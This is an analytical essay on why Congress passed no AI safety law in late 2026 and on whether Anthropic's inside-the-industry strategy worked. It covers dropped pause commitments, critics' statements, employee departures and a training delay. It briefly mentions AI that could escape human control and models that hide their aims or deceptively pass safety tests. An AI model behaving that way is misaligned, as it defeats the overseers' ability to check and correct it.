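The September records show how quickly legislators came to see the drawbacks of acting. Semafor reported momentum on 10 September, renewed disagreement on the 11th, a shrinking chance to act on the 16th and a standstill on the 29th. Senators went from enthusiasm to deadlock in 19 days, while the press was still paying close attention. In the middle of this period, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, described an industry struggling to turn its warnings into action.

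Public interest did not clearly collapse too. Sanders was still campaigning for a pause in November, and lawmakers from both parties were forming a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus by early December. New events kept the issue in the news, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of security incidents. If there were no new events and attention halved every month (a rate invented for illustration), about 7% of September's interest would remain when the new Congress meets in January. A series of incidents can keep interest much higher, but campaigners cannot count on one.

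In a Quinnipiac survey, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). These answers don't show how much AI matters to voters, who can want guardrails and still choose a candidate for other reasons. A better measure of public attention is how many people call AI the country's most important problem.

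The November elections also don't clearly show that voters wanted an AI law. Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. Democrats, who had pressed harder for rules, won control of both chambers, which improved the prospects for a law. But voters had other complaints. An AP-NORC poll published on 1 October found that only 17% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living. Both networks of AI donors had also mostly avoided contested races by then.

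So far Kingdon's account fits better. Officials had recognised a problem and had several proposals, but political conditions were poor because the House was about to leave and the president was hostile. However, after any failure an observer can name something that was not ready, so the theory will need a harder test in 2027. If a Democratic Congress has an agreed text and AI stays in the news but no law passes, Trump's opposition will be the most likely reason.

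A law passed so soon would also have been surprising. By 5 December, only 88 days had passed since Coxon's resignation. In the four-country study by Bernardi and colleagues, legislation took about a year to respond to public priorities. Congress can act faster in a crisis, as it did after the financial collapse of 2008 and the arrival of COVID-19. But in those cases millions of people were already losing money or falling ill, whereas most of what Coxon warned about had not happened. Warner, a former technology executive, complained that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

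### What outsiders had ready

Campaigners were well prepared. Safety groups had helped write California's bills, and both California and New York had laws on frontier AI that Congress could copy. The bills from Lieu and Moran, Trahan and Obernolte, and Hawley and Blumenthal could build on this earlier work. Solender reports that the September warnings revived such proposals.

They had not agreed on which proposal to support. September was also a test of the safety groups' decision in June to wait for a better offer than Trahan and Obernolte's first draft. Public concern grew greatly, as the groups had expected, and Trahan's November proposal on state laws was closer to what they wanted. But if they had accepted the draft in June, it might have been a finished bill by September, ready for a vote in the four days that the House had left.

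That alternative was never very likely, because House Democrats and unions had also opposed the draft, and Trump might have vetoed the result. Still, it shows a drawback of waiting for public attention to rise before bargaining. The attention gives a campaign more bargaining power, but the campaign may have too little time left to use it.

The AIDS activists had handled this better when they cut their demands to about five within two weeks of the FDA protest. But they were a small group and could make that choice themselves. The supporters of AI regulation in 2026 included unions, senators, researchers and billionaires, and nobody had the authority to choose five demands for all of them.

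### Why there was no law

The failure was mostly due to presidential opposition and the calendar. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House, which Johnson controlled. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Republicans who might have supported mild rules had little reason to defy him for a bill that would probably fail.

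Trump's opposition is only part of the explanation, because Congress has also struggled to regulate technology under other presidents. A Senate working group on AI published recommendations in 2024, but little followed. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety repeatedly stalled. Republican Senator Rick Scott asked why anyone expected AI to be different when Congress had not even passed a budget.

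Competition with China was the main argument against slowing down. Trump used it, and many supporters of regulation took it seriously. Amodei said he would accept a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, but thought this unlikely. He preferred to pace development in democracies while slowing China through controls on chips, better security at American laboratories, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

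Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a different conclusion from the rivalry with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He therefore says the United States should pause its AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal. If the negotiations failed, American companies could resume their research, going as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

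Competition with China is a weaker argument against modest rules than against a pause. A few weeks of testing before a release would reduce the American lead much less than a year without training. Warner argued on television that the country could strengthen safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). Yet Cruz blocked Warner's testing bill too, so fear of China cannot easily explain the whole outcome.

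Divided demands made it harder to get the 60 votes needed in the Senate. In an invented example, 35 senators want strict limits on training, 35 want a duty of care, and 30 want no law. If the first two groups each reject the other's bill, neither bill gets more than 35 votes, although 70 senators want regulation. Either bill would pass if both groups accepted it as better than nothing. Moderates and radicals can help each other by making different demands in public, but to pass a law they still have to vote for the same bill.

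The divisions went beyond Congress. Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026) that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption ignores data centres and military uses of AI. Critics like Lennard also want to restrain the industry, but they have little reason to campaign for a speed limit designed by one of its chief executives.

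### Whose regulation?

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's second plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a startup cannot. He thought the plan would be especially unsuitable for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

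Fixed compliance costs can favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 40% at one with $50 million. A revenue threshold can remove most of this problem. Above SB 53's threshold of $500 million, the same cost would be at most 4% of revenue. But some supporters of regulation do not want to exempt small models, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

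The mandatory audits in Amodei's plan could discourage new companies, as Sacks says, but the waiting period would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and could give weaker rivals time to catch up. That makes it a poor way to protect a leader, unless the leader's rivals also have to wait and can never close the gap.

Trump and Sacks also gave nearly opposite reasons for suspicion. Trump thought strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, while Sacks thought it would protect them from competitors. They could each be right about different rules, but not about the same rule. The government already opposed regulation and could use either argument.

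Other critics of the companies did not conclude that the country needed fewer rules. Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked to slow the race down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected to industry self-regulation and thought regulation could improve the incentives that drive companies to take risks. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, said technology executives write the laws and fund the politicians, so Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". He wanted a president and cabinet who would break that pattern.

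The companies replied that no firm can safely slow down alone. Coxon had given the same reason why worried researchers kept working. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". This is the race problem from the earlier model, and a law is the obvious solution. But the argument only justifies a common rule, and doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI should write it.

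The agreement among outsiders, employees and executives was therefore less powerful than it looked, because they all wanted somebody else to act. The people who could pass a federal law either opposed one or had not settled on a text. In the test for complementarity, if a president will reject a bill whoever asks for it, the chance of success is close to zero for insiders alone, outsiders alone or both together, so combining them adds almost nothing to the bill's chances under that president. Their combined efforts could still prepare a bill for a different president, or make a veto politically damaging enough to change this president's mind.

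## Anthropic as an attempt at influence from inside the industry

In most of the earlier cases, insiders tried to influence an institution that somebody else had created. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their own company in 2021, partly to change how the rest of the industry behaved. They expected others to build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic did, and wanted a developer that took the dangers seriously to be among the leaders. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, but many people who shared its founders' worries thought it was making the danger worse.

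### The founding argument

Amodei explains the strategy in his second essay on pacing. He thinks the danger depends on how developers build AI, so he expects a careful company can make AI safer by developing better methods and publishing them. The company would need leading models for this research, because weaker ones may not show the most dangerous behaviour. Governments might also listen more closely to a company that built the technology and would have to obey any new rules.

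Amodei calls the intended effect on competitors a "Race to the Top", and his main example is recruitment. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

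This mechanism should spread cheap practices more easily than expensive ones. Suppose that a safety practice would help a company hire ten more researchers, each worth $3 million to it. The company gains if the practice costs less than $30 million. Publishing a set of test results would easily qualify, but a three-month delay that costs $300 million would not. (These numbers are invented.)

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence over competitors when it leads, but that a strong leader makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz objects that competitors end up in two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's own practices are still badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can push others to improve without leading, though less powerfully.

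Coxon said Anthropic's leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Any company can believe this about its rivals, and if several do, each has a reason to speed up.

### Did rivals follow?

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that other developers followed Anthropic's example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework from a leading developer. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks.

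Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. The evaluators who later became METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Plausibly, outsiders proposed the practice, Anthropic showed that a company could adopt it, and governments made it awkward for others to refuse. That would mean insiders and outsiders complemented each other, but the companies might also have acted on the governments' request alone.

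Later evidence is mixed. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's peers were coming to support policies it had advocated for years. A month later the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta had risen from sixth place overall to fourth. But xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models, whose customers can add their own controls.

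Competition also pushed companies to loosen their limits on military use. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications and had gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. When Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms instead. Companies copied documents and tests, which are fairly easy to adopt, but not a refusal that could lose them a major customer, which is roughly what the recruitment example predicts.

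### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels biologists use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. A more dangerous model would require better security and stronger safeguards against misuse. If its models became more capable than its precautions allowed, Anthropic would pause their further development or delay their release until the precautions were sufficient. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for competitors to match it.

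The promise gave employees a text they could hold their managers to, and outsiders a way to tell whether the company was keeping its word. Some critics doubted its practical effect. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, argued that fundraising and competition influenced Anthropic's decisions more than its formal guardrails did.

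In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. In April 2025 OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

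Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is again the race problem, but here it fears a loss to safety as well as to profit. The argument is coherent, but it also suggests that the Race to the Top had failed for pausing, the most demanding practice. If competitors had made equally firm promises, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop its own.

California's SB 53 may also have mattered, since its penalties for violating a framework had made it slightly riskier to leave a firm promise in writing. The Pentagon was also pressuring Anthropic in February, but over military uses of Claude rather than pauses in training.

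Anthropic can still decide to pause, but without the old commitment, it is harder for an employee or an outsider to show that it should have paused and did not.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and a coalition of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

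The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, who had also signed the 2025 letter about OpenAI's restructuring. The heads of ControlAI and CeSIA both signed, though they disagree about private advice and public campaigns. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

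CAIS also charged in its announcement that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had weakened its safety framework in February, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. CAIS has first-hand knowledge of the lobbying because its political arm sponsored SB 1047. It may also still resent the changes to the bill that Anthropic obtained.

Since then, Anthropic has supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. In his June essay, Amodei argued that the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too unclear for detailed rules, which might have been costly while missing the real dangers. He thought governments should require transparency first and use what they learned to write stricter laws. This is a reasonable defence of caution in 2024, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion because it expected to face the rules.

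The statement makes no specific demand, perhaps because its signatories could not have agreed on one. Verdon signed it, and so did Nate Soares, who wants AI development to stop. Without a specific demand to meet, Anthropic could not end the criticism by making a particular concession. The statement did no visible damage to the share sale. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. In its prospectus, Anthropic had warned investors of the opposite danger, that its views on safety could provoke "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

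Critics could nonetheless help the Race to the Top work. A company has a reason to earn its reputation for safety if it might lose researchers after well-founded public criticism. If it can keep that reputation whatever it does, it can win recruits through branding alone. This depends on critics distinguishing better companies from worse ones, which is difficult for a coalition that includes both safety campaigners and people who want AI to develop faster.

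Amodei published his second pacing essay 12 days after the statement, and it answers some of the same criticism. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits "many mistakes" but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not.

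### Should safety-minded employees leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio had already appealed more directly to the staff of all the leading companies. He addressed researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicted with their company's main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He rejected the argument that American companies must hurry to beat China and did not expect governments to act in time.

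Bengio's case is partly psychological. He writes that for years he played down warnings about AI because he wanted to continue the research he loved, and he suspects that employees are making the same mistake. If he is right, their belief that they do more good inside is weak evidence that they do, since they would probably believe it even if it were false.

Bengio concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in their choice, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and tells his readers that it needs "people like you".

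The case for staying assumes that the race will continue without the people who leave. Roger Dearnaley applied this argument to Anthropic as a whole in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If AI had an 80% chance of turning out well with Anthropic developing it quickly, but only a 60% chance with a competitor developing it, stopping alone would be a bad bet.

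The comparison leaves out the chance that Anthropic will lose the race anyway, and the possibility that its participation makes everybody hurry. Let q be the chance that Anthropic gets there first, and d the amount by which its participation lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome. If Anthropic stays in the race, the chance of a good outcome is

0.8q + 0.6(1 − q) − d = 0.6 + 0.2q − d.

If Anthropic leaves, the chance is 0.6, so staying is better only if d is less than 0.2q. With a one-in-three chance of winning, Anthropic's participation does net harm if d is more than about 6.7 percentage points. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is about the size of d, which nobody has measured.

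An individual employee has a much smaller effect on the race, and their effect on colleagues may matter more. If a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are seriously worried about safety, and 200 of the worried ones leave, the worried share falls from 30% to 12.5%. The company loses the people most likely to object to a dangerous release, and the worried researchers who stay have fewer allies. Colleagues can also be easier to persuade than the public because they can look at the same unpublished test results. When Coxon resigned, a colleague still at Anthropic confirmed that the danger was real.

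But a company may depend on its safety researchers enough that losing 200 of them would force it to change. Staff could use that leverage without resigning first, for example by agreeing on the conditions under which they would leave together. Such an agreement would address one weakness of Bengio's appeal, since people who respond to it one at a time give up their access without putting much pressure on their employer.

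Joe Benton chose a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic had been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the breach at Hugging Face. An evaluator with Benton's experience knows what to ask a company and no longer depends on it for a salary.

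People who leave a company are not always free to criticise it. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic had used concealed clauses in severance agreements that forbade criticism, and backed down only after the public outcry over OpenAI's similar terms. If so, outsiders who criticised OpenAI also helped free former Anthropic employees to speak.

### Later releases and a delayed training run

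By late November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which is based on more than two dozen sources. VandeHei and Allen add that some staff wanted to stop training new models entirely. The sources show that more than a few people were concerned, but not what share of employees were.

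Six days after the report, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than Anthropic had at the time. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

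Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also promised an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Dearnaley interprets Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety.

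Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up almost half of it. But Lifland's median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this figure from his model is slightly low. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement.

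### Who or what caused the delay?

Employees, outside critics, safety findings and commercial interests could each have contributed.

| Possible cause | Public evidence | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Many reportedly thought the strongest internal models unsafe to release | Dated objections from staff and managers' replies |
| Outside criticism | Bengio's appeal and the CAIS statement came shortly before the disclosure | The date of the decision, and any discussion of critics or lost recruits |
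| Safety findings | Anthropic said its alignment and security fell short of the standard it wanted | Test results, and the written standard |
| Commercial reasons | The share price rose, and the delay protects valuable technology | The original training schedule, and what the chips did during the six weeks |

Safety findings and employees' concerns are the most convincing explanation, and the two are hard to separate because employees run the tests. Anthropic's stated reason is specific enough that someone with access could check it. A false account would also have been risky because so many staff were already talking to a journalist.

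The CAIS statement probably came too late to be the main cause of the delay. Anthropic had planned to start the training run in November, so it may well have decided to delay it before the statement appeared. Earlier criticism, including the alarm in September, had more time to affect the decision. Mills's report came later still, although the staff she described could have been raising their concerns internally for months.

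Commercial motives are harder to rule out. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The rise weakens the claim that the delay was a sacrifice, though it does not show that the company delayed training to please investors, who may have liked something else in the announcement. Better security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, prevents criminals from misusing them and also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use its chips to refine them, as it might have done anyway.

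OpenAI, whose founders had a different strategy from Anthropic's, paused part of its training after the breach at Hugging Face and later scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. A company can therefore restrain itself without having been founded on Anthropic's argument, at least after an embarrassing failure. Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that scrapping the model looked like a good call, but that the decision should not have been OpenAI's to make.

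Outsiders may now be better able to check Anthropic's account. In September the company granted evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and some have begun work. They could compare the training schedule with the dates of the test results and employees' objections. Publishing their conclusion would be enough, without any confidential documents, provided that Anthropic could not veto it.

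### When safety work helps the business

Some people who work on AI safety think companies can turn much of their work into a commercial advantage. In their view, a company invests in safety because reliable models attract customers and prevent lawsuits. It will keep investing until another dollar spent on safety earns less than one spent on making models more capable. If idealistic staff or charities do some of the safety work cheaply, the company can spend what it saves on building its next model faster.

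Suppose that a company would spend $100 million on preventing its models from damaging customers' files, and a charity gives it research worth $20 million. The company might cut its own spending to $80 million. Its customers would be no safer than before, and it would have another $20 million for larger models. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

The argument applies best to safety work that helps to sell the current product. It is much weaker for research into whether a future model might hide its aims from its developers, because that research earns little today. Motivated staff may also do better work than the market requires. For example, a researcher who fears deception would keep looking for it when a company that only wants to look safe might accept a test that a deceptive model can pass. And if a company's leaders sincerely care about safety, they might spend the savings on more safety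 work.

Outside pressure can change how much a company gains from spending on safety. After the breach at Hugging Face, AI companies had more reason to fear lawsuits and new laws. If the company in the example now wanted to spend $150 million on safety, the charity's gift would still replace some of its spending, but the total would be $50 million higher. Employees who had already identified the worst problems could help the company spend that money well.

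A more troubling version of the argument is that good safety teams prevent the small disasters that would persuade governments to act. Leaving a known fault in place for that reason would be perverse, since people could get hurt and the disaster might not stay small. Companies could instead publish the failures that their safety teams catch in time, so that governments can learn from them without anyone being harmed.
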